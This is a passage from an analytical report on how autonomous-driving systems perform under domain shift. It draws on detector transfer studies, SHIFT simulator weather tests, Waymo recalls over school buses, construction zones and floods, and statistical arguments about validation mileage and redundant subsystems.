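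The German-trained detector scored 11.9 on American cars mainly because its boxes were the wrong size, not because it missed most of the cars. When Wang and colleagues accepted an overlap of 0.4 on the German recordings, the detectors trained elsewhere did about as well as the local one, so these detectors had found the cars but misjudged their dimensions. The best-selling car in the United States was a pickup about 5 metres long, while in Germany it was the Volkswagen Golf, at about 4 metres. Lidar measures only the near side of a car, so the detector has to estimate the rest from the cars in its training data.

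Small errors in size are enough to fail the test. Suppose a box lies entirely within the true one, but its length is 20% too small and its width and height are each 10% too small. Seen from above, the overlap is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which passes. In three dimensions it is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.65, which fails. This may partly explain why the German-trained detector scored 45.2 on Waymo's data when boxes were compared from above, but only 11.9 in three dimensions.

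To check the explanation, Wang and colleagues replaced the dimensions of each detected car with the true ones, leaving the position and direction of the box unchanged. The score on Waymo's data rose from 11.9 to 77.1. A developer in a new country doesn't have the true dimensions of each car, but can get the average from vehicle registrations or sales figures. The researchers therefore calculated the difference in average car size between the datasets, stretched the German cars and their lidar points by that amount, and trained the detector further on the altered scenes. They also tried adding the difference directly to the detector's boxes, and training the detector further on ten labelled scenes from the new place.

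| Detector tested on Waymo's data | Score from above | Score in 3D |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Waymo's data | 90.1 | 85.3 |
| Trained around Karlsruhe | 45.2 | 11.9 |
| Same, average difference added to boxes | 86.1 | 16.2 |
| Same, trained further on resized cars | 84.6 | 53.3 |
| Same, trained further on ten local scenes | 87.4 | 70.9 |

Resizing the training cars recovered 41 of the 73 points the detector lost in three dimensions, or 56%. Ten labelled scenes recovered 80%. Adding the difference in car size to the predicted boxes did little in three dimensions, and it reduced the score from 13.1 to 3.9 in the move from Waymo's data to Karlsruhe. Wang and colleagues suggest that this overcorrects, because the detector already adjusts its boxes somewhat to the size of the cars in view.

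The correction needs no labels from the new place, but finding out that size was the problem did require them. Without labelled American cars, a developer could not have told whether the detector's boxes were too small, and would have had no particular reason to check size first. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg, 2024) lists traffic signs, vehicle types, emergency signals and road layouts among the regional differences that can make detection worse. It also scores a network's recognition of an object separately from its placement of the box, which would have shown at once what kind of problem the German detector had.

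The five datasets differed in sensors as well as place. Each project used its own lidar, and Waymo's recordings have ten times as many lidar points per car as those of nuScenes. The detector trained on nuScenes scored 73.4 from above on nuScenes data and 89.0 on Lyft's data from Palo Alto, presumably because Lyft's sensors gave it a clearer view. Some moves within the United States lowered the score from above very little. The detector trained in Palo Alto scored 87.0 from above on Waymo's data, only 3 points less than the detector trained on that data, although in three dimensions it was 21 points behind.

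### Planned paths in Boston and Singapore

The nuScenes dataset allows a cleaner comparison because one project recorded both of its cities, Boston and Singapore. Researchers now use it to test end-to-end driving models, which turn sensor data directly into a planned path. *CityGen* (2026) points out that the standard nuScenes test includes scenes from both cities in training and testing, so a good score doesn't show that a model can drive well in an unfamiliar city.

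*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model named SparseDrive was trained only on the Boston portion of the training data (55.8%) and then tested in three districts of Singapore. The path error is the average distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. The collision rate is the share of planned paths that would have hit something. The last two columns give the results after a method adapted the model to the new district during the test.

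| Test area | Path error | Collision rate | Path error, adapted | Collision rate, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% | – | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% | 1.25 m | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% | 0.90 m | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% | 0.98 m | 0.06% |

The path error was about twice as large in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, as in Boston. The collision rate was 10 to 51 times as high, but a single extra collision in Boston would change those ratios drastically. The standard validation set has 6,019 images for both cities together, and 0.01% of that is less than one image.

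The differences within Singapore may be more informative. One-North and Queenstown had almost the same path error, but the collision rate in One-North was four and a half times higher. A path that strays by a metre is harmless if it enters an empty lane but can cause a collision if it veers towards a parked lorry. A developer who had tested the model only in Queenstown would have underestimated its collision rate in One-North.

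An experiment like this can't show whether the model did worse in Singapore because the city was unfamiliar or because it is harder to drive in, since the same model might do worse there even if it had been trained there. *ExpertAD* (2025), which tested other models in both directions, describes Boston as more challenging because errors there were higher. If that also holds for SparseDrive, the Boston-trained model did worse in the easier city, and its unfamiliarity with Singapore must explain most of the drop in performance.

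A better design tests two models on the same streets when only one was trained on data from that city. *CityGen* does this for detection, segmentation (labelling each part of the scene) and planning. It compares a model trained on all of nuScenes with one trained only on the Singapore data, and tests both in Boston. The first model also has more training data, which may explain part of its advantage.

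*RoCA* (2025) gives an idea of how much local data can help in scenes where the car has to turn, which are harder than driving straight. A version of SparseDrive moved from Boston to Singapore had a path error of 1.06 m and a collision rate of 0.28%. Further training on drives recorded in Singapore reduced these to 0.79 m and 0.20%. When the move was from Singapore to Boston, local training cut the path error from 1.01 m to 0.67 m and the collision rate from 0.24% to 0.12%. RoCA's own method adapted the models without using the recorded human paths as the right answers, and its path errors were within 2 cm of those from local training.

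Driving policies can also be adapted to a new city without recordings of local human drivers. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) moved policies from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh. The adapted policies did substantially better than the unadapted ones in both cities, with the same reward function and settings. This improvement means that the original policies had lost a good deal of performance in the move.

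In the nuScenes tests, researchers compare each plan with a recording of a human's drive, so the car never follows the plan and other road users never brake or swerve in response to it. A plan may differ from the human's path and be just as safe. The collision rates are also far too high for a finished product. At one plan per second, a rate of 0.51% would mean a colliding plan about every three minutes. These experiments are evidence that a new city can make a planner worse, but they give little idea of how much a robotaxi's crash rate would change.

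### Children and traffic officers

The mix of road users also changes with place, and it affects the overall miss rate as the share of snow does. A detector that misses 1% of adults and 3% of children misses 1.1% of all pedestrians in a test where 5% are children, and 2% outside a school at drop-off time, where half may be children. The same applies to wheelchair users, or to people with dark skin at night, if the detector misses them more often than others.

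Even a large test may measure such a gap poorly. Among 10,000 pedestrians there would be 500 children, and the detector would miss about 15 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate among children would then run from about 1.7% to 4.9%, while the interval for adults would be narrower, at roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. The developer would know that a gap exists but not whether the detector misses children twice or five times as often as adults.

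A higher miss rate matters only if it leads to a worse outcome, and a car can also hit someone it has detected. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) recorded that the child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV during drop-off hours, with other children and a crossing guard nearby.

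*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's account that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If this is right, the detector worked and the car reacted better than a person would have. But the comparison starts when the child appeared. A careful driver might already have been going more slowly past double-parked cars outside a school, and detection scores can't show whether the car should have been too. NHTSA is examining how the system is meant to behave in school zones, including its speed.

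Traffic officers are another group that driving systems must do more than detect. The systems must also understand and remember their gestures. *ExpertAD* describes a scene in which an existing model failed to detect an officer ahead and planned a path that veered towards him. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its software over intersections with manual traffic control. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view.

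### School buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights on and stop arm extended, so that children can cross. In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around such a bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. It said the car first stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and down its left side, close to the students getting off.

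Blad reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by December and 23 by late January. Atlanta's schools counted nine since May 2025. Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, and a city without them would have recorded fewer violations even if the cars behaved the same way. The counts therefore do not establish that the problem is local, perhaps related to the buses or the width of the streets. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes NHTSA's view that, given the distance the fleet had driven, "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high".

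Waymo attributes the problem to a software change rather than to place in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the notice for a software recall of 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had long ago designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and drove it on to clear the road. The first known case was on 22 September, a few days after Waymo had deployed the release widely. The company sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November.

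A plain design fault best explains these early cases, because the behaviour began with a particular release and the mechanism would operate at any stopped school bus. But this explanation is Waymo's own, and it can be tested. If any of Atlanta's nine violations happened between May and mid-September, the August release can't be the whole cause.

The case also shows a limit of kilometre counts. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that introduced the fault, so any school buses the fleet had met by then did not test the new software. A developer who counts old test kilometres as evidence for a new release assumes that the new software is at least as safe in every condition. Here that assumption was false, even though the streets were the same.

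Measuring the citation rate by distance also hides the problem. Waymo knew of 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, about seven weeks. At NHTSA's estimate of 2 million miles per week, that is one citation per 1.2 million miles, which sounds rare. But Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If they met 2,000 a week that autumn, the rate was one citation per 1,200 encounters, and there were probably more violations than citations.

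Violations continued after the correction. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, examined one from 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It happened in daylight, in clear weather and on a dry road. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

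That failure was partly human, and the August fault does not explain it. A detector test would have missed it too, because the remote assistant is not part of the detector. Human drivers also break this law often. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo moved. In a statement reproduced in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer cites more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin and claims that Waymo performs better around school buses. Comparing total violations can't establish this, because human drivers in Austin meet far more school buses than Waymo's cars do.

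In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the correction was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo reported that all its cars had the new software, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That period includes the summer holidays, so the cars encountered fewer school buses than its length suggests.

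This is consistent with a good overall safety record. Waymo says that in the cities where it operates, its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR notes that two independent analyses support Waymo's claim to be safer. The cases behind the recall involved no collisions, and encounters with stopped school buses, like floods, are too rare to affect the overall crash rate much.

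### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers without a driver on freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that the company's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Waymo's engineers said at the time that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. The problem that followed therefore involved a condition the company had identified before the launch.

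In June 2026 Waymo recalled the software of nearly 3,900 cars after its cars had entered freeway construction zones at least 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into construction zones that the road authorities had planned in advance. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The notice attributes the entries to the system failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

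One of the 13 cars entered a zone on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they meet the same kind of closure, so these entries, like snowy kilometres from two storms, should not be counted as independent. Clustering can also make a system look more reliable than it is, because a fleet may drive for weeks without meeting a closure that it handles badly.

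Road type explains this case better than place does. The cars entered closures in two states, where the closures were marked differently, and the recall covered every car capable of driverless freeway operation. The behaviour was not traced to one software release, as it was in the school-bus recall. The affected population goes back to March 2022, long before the passenger service on freeways began. Local differences may still matter, since the cars had trouble with ramp signs in Phoenix and cones in the Bay Area, but we can't compare the two failure rates because nobody has published how many closures the cars passed correctly in each region.

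The software also had a design fault. It gave priority to swerving around hazards, which is usually right but is dangerous when the free space is a closed lane with workers in it. This priority may have caused few problems on city streets, where cars drive more slowly. A change of road type can expose an existing software fault, in which case both the new conditions and the bad design are causes.

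Waymo updated its software between 16 and 29 June and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. The update was meant to help the cars recognize construction zones, give those zones more priority over other hazards, and slow down when they might be in one. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* gives these dates and reports that the state banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. The Department of Motor Vehicles noted that the new incidents came after corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo stopped driving on freeways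 across the country and issued another recall, for a problem with closed lanes that it could not yet fix. The company reported no injuries or collisions in these events.

A test of whether a new correction works should count closures rather than kilometres. By the zero-failure bound, 300 closures handled correctly would support a failure probability below 1 in 100 per closure at 95% confidence. The closures would all have to be different, rather than one stretch of cones that the fleet passes 300 times in a night.

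## Seasons, weather and the passage of time

A driving system can face domain shift without leaving its test city, because the city changes. Night and winter recur predictably, so developers can record them if they wait long enough. Other changes build up slowly and rarely reverse, such as a new type of vehicle, a rebuilt junction or a habit that pedestrians pick up around driverless cars. Rare events such as floods follow no schedule, and a test lasting many months may include none.

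The failure rate rises and falls with regular cycles such as the seasons. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 5% after dark, and that 10% of pedestrians appear after dark in June and 40% in December. Its overall miss rate is then 1.4% in June and 2.6% in December, so a developer who tests only in June will underestimate the December rate by almost half.

Slow drift can push the rate in one direction for years, for example if a detector often misses riders on a new kind of cargo bike that keeps getting more popular. Traffic can also change quickly. In Texas, Tesla went from 42 registered autonomous vehicles in May 2026 to more than 1,500 in November, and Waymo added 771 in six months, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). A company that finished its tests there in spring has little evidence of how its cars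 behave around other companies' robotaxis. Maps can also go out of date overnight if a road crew moves a lane. Waymo maps a city's lane markings, stop signs and crosswalks in advance, according to Westword's *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?*

### Splitting the data by date

Suppose a developer records 1,000 drives between May and September and randomly assigns 800 to training and 200 to the test. Even if the developer keeps each drive whole, both sets contain the same short nights, buses and roadworks, and neither contains snow. If ten of the drives passed through a flood on 12 July, about eight will be in training and two in the test, so the detector will be tested on a flood it was trained on. The result is a fair estimate of performance only for other drives during those five months.

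With a split by date, the developer trains the system on data from May to July and tests it on data from August and September. This is closer to deployment, where a system always drives after its training data were collected. A split by season goes further by holding out a whole winter. For rare events such as snowstorms, the developer can hold out one event at a time. A fleet might record 100 drives in each of four snowstorms and find a miss rate of 2% with a random split. Training on three storms and testing on the fourth, with each storm held out in turn, might give miss rates of 2%, 3%, 4% and 11%. The average is 5%, but the wide spread suggests that the next storm could be worse than any of these.

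Drift is harder to isolate because the seasons change at the same time. A developer can train a model on data up to July and test it on each later month to see how the failure rate grows with the model's age, but by January the model is both six months old and driving in winter. Comparing one January with the next removes most of the seasonal effect, but it takes at least a year of recording, and the weather may still differ between the two months.

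Most developers will want to train the final system on all their data, including the months they held out for testing, so the system they release will differ slightly from the one they tested. The released system is presumably better, so the measured failure rate is somewhat higher than its true rate. No split can test how the system handles an event that is missing from all the collected data.

### Weather and darkness in a simulator

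Researchers can seldom change one condition at a time in real recordings. The recordings also tend to be short, so few can capture rain setting in. Clips last up to 20 seconds in nuScenes and 40 seconds in BDD100K, a large American collection. *SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues) avoids both problems by using a driving simulator. Its dataset has 4,850 sequences from eight simulated locations. Conditions stay fixed for 50 seconds in 4,250 of them. In the other 600, day gradually turns to night, or a clear sky to cloud, rain or fog, and back again.

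The researchers trained networks only on clear daytime scenes and tested them in other conditions. Segmentation scores measure how much the areas a network labels as road, car and so on overlap with the true ones. Detection scores are average precision, and tracking scores fall when a network misses an object, detects one that isn't there or confuses two. Higher scores are better in all three columns.

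| Condition | Segmentation | Detection | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 83.6 | 46.9 | 56.2 |
| Partly cloudy | 79.3 | 47.4 | 53.4 |
| Overcast | 79.4 | 41.1 | 46.2 |
| Fog | 62.4 | 21.0 | 25.0 |
| Rain | 54.6 | 41.3 | 41.9 |
| Dawn or dusk | 60.8 | 37.3 | 44.7 |
| Night | 42.8 | 15.4 | 16.5 |

Night was the worst condition for every task, and it cut the detection score by two thirds. Whether fog or rain was worse depended on the task. Fog more than halved the detection score while rain lowered it by less than 6 points, but rain damaged segmentation more than fog did. A developer who measured only detection would conclude that rain was fairly harmless. The same weather can also impair several subsystems at once, so one may not be able to compensate when another fails.

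These drops were measured on conditions entirely absent from training. A developer should expect smaller drops in practice, because anyone with night recordings would train on them. The tests varied the weather only by day and the light only in clear weather, so they did not cover rainy nights. SHIFT also has no snow.

Simulated weather may also differ from real weather. Sun and colleagues ran similar tests on real images from BDD100K and found the same ranking of methods and similar downward trends. The match was poorer for expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a network is and how often it is right. For a standard segmentation network, the gap grew from 3.3% on clear days to 64.7% at night in the simulator, and from 9.6% to 48.6% on real images. In simulated rain it was 64.3%, but in real rain it was only 7.7%, slightly better than on real clear days. Darkness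 therefore made confidence scores misleading in both settings, but the simulator greatly exaggerated the effect of rain.

An accuracy estimate that averages confidence scores could therefore be wrong by nearly 50 percentage points at night.

Further training on unlabelled recordings of the new condition had mixed results. In rain, direct training raised the segmentation score from 54.6 to 61.0, and gradual training, which started with lighter rain, raised it to 64.9. At night, gradual training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.3, still 36 points below the score on a clear day. In fog, the score fell from 62.4 to 59.1 with direct training and to 57.3 with gradual training. A developer without labelled fog images would not have known that the extra training had made the network worse.

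### The floods of 2026

Waymo opened a limited service in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2026. On 4 April one of its cars, which was empty, got caught in high water at a street corner. On the night of 20 April another empty car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the system detected water that might be impassable, slowed the car and kept going. WPXI (2026) reported that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek and that crews recovered it four days later.

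Waymo restricted its operations the same day, and its safety board decided on a recall on 24 April. The recall became public in May and covered 3,791 vehicles, the company's whole fleet according to *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles* (Pope and Salazar, 2026). According to the recall notice, the defect is that the software "may slow but not stop" on faster roads when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross.

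Waymo first narrowed the ODD rather than changing how the software reacted to water. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places where flooding was likely. This works only if the company can predict where the water will be. On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and several Waymos got stranded. The company told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that only one needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were briefly held up. The newspaper's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026) reported that service in the city was suspended for a week. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reported that one of the newspaper's journalists was in a car that drove through flooded roads several times before leaving her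 stranded.

The suspension in San Antonio lasted almost five months. Karlis (2026), in *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers*, reported that passenger service resumed on 17 September. By then Waymo had made its weather alerts faster and updated its software to detect floodwater and route around it, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). The company also audited flood-prone areas, a spokesperson said in KSAT's *Are driverless cars 'Waymo' or way less expensive?* (2026). KSAT reported that Waymo opened the service to all riders in the city in October, though the cars still did not use freeways there.

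Another flood followed soon after the system was updated. On 18 November, 59 millimetres of rain fell on downtown San Francisco, close to the November average of 66. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet in advance, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026), but it did not halt the Bay Area service until shortly after 11 a.m. The city's mayor reported at least five cars stuck on flooded streets. CBS News described one as disabled and blocking traffic on Bayshore Boulevard. Elsewhere, a passenger waited half an hour before Waymo's staff moved her car into the right-hand lane by remote control.

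It is unclear whether this was a repeat of the April failure. The recall update did what it was meant to do if the cars stopped at the edge of deep water, even if they then blocked an intersection, but not if they drove in and stalled. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the cars as "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water, which leaves both possibilities open.

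Service resumed the next day. Before the next storm, Waymo took its cars off the road at 4 a.m. on 23 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported that it had also paused the Bay Area service over a flash flood warning in December 2025. These pauses are sensible, but a fleet that parks before every flood has no flood failures and gathers no evidence about how it would handle a flood. If Waymo later relaxes the rule, its clean record from the parked days won't support that decision.

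### What earlier mileage could have shown

Before San Antonio, Waymo already had a long record elsewhere. Its safety statistics up to January 2025 covered 56.7 million miles in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Austin, which Westword describes as mostly dry and warm. Nobody has published how many flooded fast roads the cars met on the way. Suppose it was one per 10 million miles, or about six in all. Had the cars handled all six correctly, the probability of failure at the next one could still have been as high as 39% at 95% confidence:

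1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

In a city where a car meets such a road once per 100,000 miles, that would allow a flood failure about every 256,000 miles. Another 50 million miles in the same four cities would add only about five encounters.

Waymo's earlier mileage included a warning from Phoenix, where cars carrying passengers had got stuck in floodwater, including during a storm in September 2025. The company paused its service there for three days. Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date* reports that nobody was hurt and that the cars were towed to safety. Crash and injury statistics would not include such events, so the failure had occurred in a dry city but did not appear in the failure rates that Waymo advertised. It is unknown whether the Phoenix cars had also detected the water, slowed and driven on. The recall notice gives only a brief chronology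 that starts on 20 April and omits Phoenix and the San Antonio incident of 4 April.

Better data on water detection would not have helped much either. On 20 April the system detected the water but responded wrongly. A developer could have found this fault by driving a car at 40 mph towards a flooded lane on a test track. If the software drove on half the time, five attempts would have had a 97% chance of exposing the fault. The developer mainly needed to learn that the fault existed, and a few hours of testing with a water tanker might have been more useful for that than millions of miles on dry roads. It is hard to think of such a test beforehand, but the September storm in Phoenix was a strong hint that one was needed.

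### Driving in snow

Snow is easier to anticipate than a flood, and Waymo has announced a four-step method for preparing for it. The company first identifies which winter conditions matter. It then designs the system to distinguish between snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, to slow down when the tyres lose grip, and to keep its sensors clean with heating elements. It validates the result on public roads, on closed courses where the car can safely lose traction, and in simulation. Lastly, it sets rules for when the cars may operate in local conditions.

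By October 2025, Waymo had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow in places such as Upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. That is a small distance for measuring rare failures. If the total was 50,000 miles with no failures, the zero-failure bound would be about one failure per 17,000 miles. If those miles were spread evenly over five kinds of winter road, the bound for each kind would be about one per 3,300 miles. Waymo did not give the number of failures or say how many of the miles were driverless. When a specialist behind the wheel takes over, the developer has to judge whether the car would have failed without help, and the failure count depends on that judgment.

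Simulation and closed courses can fill some of the gap, especially for rare events such as a loss of grip on ice. Their value depends on how realistic they are, and simulators can be far off, as the exaggerated rain in SHIFT shows. Waymo's simulator may be much better, but to judge it, outsiders would need to compare its predictions for real snowy drives with the results of those drives.

The company expected to practise in Denver during the winter of 2025–26, but Westword reported that the city had its hottest and driest winter in nearly a century and that the cars encountered hardly any snow there. A dataset collected there that winter would have counted as winter data by date but contained few of the conditions that make winter driving difficult. A split by season should therefore use recorded weather as well as dates, and test results from one winter may be a poor guide to performance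 in the next.

Waymo's spokesperson said that what one vehicle learns benefits the whole fleet, whether it drives through snowstorms in Minneapolis or freezing temperatures in Florida. That is a good argument for training on data from many places, but a failure rate measured in Minneapolis applies to Denver only if the cars fail about as often in a given kind of snow in both cities. Differences in ploughing are one reason to doubt that. Frances Zhu, who studies autonomous systems at the Colorado School of Mines, told Westword that these systems struggle with inconsistent ploughing and partly covered roads, and that black ice is nearly invisible even to advanced sensors. Waymo itself said in March 2026 that it was still learning "how each city responds to snow" (Hunt, 2026, *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall*).

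That month Waymo released videos of its cars in slush and snow in six places. The videos show that the system can drive in such conditions, but not how often it fails, because Waymo chose the clips. The Philadelphia footage was from a freshly ploughed street with a light dusting of snow, though the cars faced worse conditions in New York, Denver and Detroit.

There is little public evidence about driverless operation in snow. In July 2025 a Waymo product director told officials in Boston that the company had not yet validated its system for "fully driverless operations" in snow, according to The Denver Gazette's *Finger pushing* (2025). Waymo was still validating its newest system when it began driving in Minneapolis that November (Waymo, 2025) and when it announced its return to Boston in February (Waymo, 2026). It opened driverless rides in Denver in September 2026 but did not say whether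 the cars would drive in snow, according to TNW. In late November the Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo was still testing in snow and winter conditions. The Denver launch is therefore weak evidence that the cars can drive themselves in snow, because Waymo could have launched there even if it planned to suspend service whenever snow fell.

### Old kilometres and new software

The driving system also changes over time. Waymo says its cars had covered over 270 million autonomous miles by the end of June 2026, but no single version of the system drove them all. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and receives a new release every six weeks. Each release then covers 12 million miles. Even if a release had no failures in that distance, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be 1 in 4 million miles. If a single version had driven 270 million miles without a failure, the bound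 would be 1 in 90 million.

Discarding all earlier test results with every release would be too strict, because most of the software stays the same. A developer can replay stored sensor recordings through a new pedestrian detector and compare its misses with those of the old one. Replay is less useful for testing driving decisions. If the new software brakes earlier than the old, the recording no longer shows what the car would have seen next or how the driver behind would have reacted.

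The flooding recall shows that the value of miles driven before a change depends on what changed. NHTSA defines the recalled product as the driving system before the operational changes of 20 April 2026. Those changes restricted where and when the cars could drive, so earlier miles under conditions that remained in the ODD were still evidence about the same software. The later update to flood detection changed the software itself, so every earlier encounter with water was evidence about a version that no longer existed. The school-bus recall showed that updating one behaviour can also disturb another, so the developer can't safely assume that only floods need testing again.

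New hardware makes earlier driving records even less reliable as a measure of a system's current performance. In October 2025, Waymo described its sixth-generation system, which has redesigned sensors, as "informed by" more than 100 million fully autonomous miles. Earlier generations presumably drove those miles, since Waymo didn't announce the new system's move to fully autonomous operation until months later. The miles can help engineers design and train the new system, but its failure rate depends on how the new sensors and software perform together.

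Some researchers want networks to keep learning while the car drives, which would change the system slightly from hour to hour. Sun and colleagues tested this by having a segmentation network adjust to every incoming frame as a simulated day turned to night and back. The network improved at night, but its daytime performance fell and did not recover when daylight returned. The settings that helped most at night also caused the largest loss by day. A failure rate measured on the original network in daylight would no longer apply the next morning, even on the same street in the same weather.

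## The case for testing redundant subsystems separately

Each new season, city or software release makes some of a developer's old test kilometres less useful, so developers look for ways to reduce the test distance they need. One proposal is to build the system from redundant subsystems and test each one separately.

### The product argument

Suppose a developer wants to show that its car misses an obstacle and crashes less than once in 100 million hours. By the zero-failure bound, a direct test takes about 300 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence. Now suppose that the car has a camera subsystem as well as a radar and lidar subsystem, and that it brakes when either one detects an obstacle. It then crashes only if both miss the obstacle. If each subsystem fails in 1 hour out of 10,000 and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is

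1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

The developer can show a rate of 1 in 10,000 with only about 30,000 failure-free hours per subsystem.

The argument works only if each subsystem can do the whole task. If the camera reads the traffic lights and the radar measures distances, neither can cover for the other. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, describes a design meant to meet this condition in *True Redundancy*. It built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. Its production design combines the two subsystems, each of which builds its own full model of the surroundings. The company claims that "tens of thousands of hours" of data are enough to validate one subsystem, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges its sensor data before building a model. These figures are of the same order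 of magnitude as the 30,000 and 300 million hours in the example.

In describing its safety methodology, Mobileye multiplies the subsystems' probabilities of missing a critical object in the same way. It also uses different methods within a subsystem, such as recognising a vehicle by its appearance in one camera and locating it by triangulation from several.

In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020), who worked at Intel and Mobileye, sets a target of one dangerous sensing failure per 10 million hours. He requires each of two subsystems to fail no more than once per 10,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both would fail together at most once per 100 million hours. A fleet of 100 cars could test each subsystem's failure rate in a few months.

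However, he overstates the difficulty of the alternative. He equates 10 million hours at 30 mph with 30 billion miles, but the distance is 300 million miles. A test at 95% confidence would require about 900 million miles without a failure. At the 2 million miles a week that NHTSA estimated for Waymo's fleet in 2025, this would take almost nine years with unchanged software. That is still impractical, but a larger fleet could complete the test.

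The product also depends on the unit of time. The calculation above counts a joint failure whenever both subsystems fail in the same hour, even if the failures are 40 minutes apart. If we count by the minute instead, each subsystem fails in 1 minute out of 600,000, and two independent ones fail in the same minute only about once in 6 billion hours. Before multiplying the rates, the developer therefore has to define how close together two failures must be to count as a joint failure.

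### Approximate independence

Braking whenever either subsystem detects an obstacle makes misses rarer but false alarms more common. If each subsystem raises a false alarm once per 1,000 hours, the car brakes unnecessarily about once per 500 hours. Weast thinks this is only uncomfortable as long as other drivers keep their distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, consider it potentially dangerous, because a car that brakes hard at high speed may be hit from behind. They therefore use three subsystems and determine by majority vote whether a situation is dangerous.

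Their target is one accident caused by a sensing mistake per billion hours, which they put at a thousandth of the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers. To test this directly, a developer would have to record the driving of 3.3 million cars for a year. The three Mobileye researchers avoid this with an assumption slightly weaker than independence. They call two failures "one side c-approximate independent" if

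P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails)

The subsystems fail together no more often than independent ones would if c = 1, and up to ten times as often if c = 10. The definition sets no lower limit because failing together less often than independent subsystems is not a problem.

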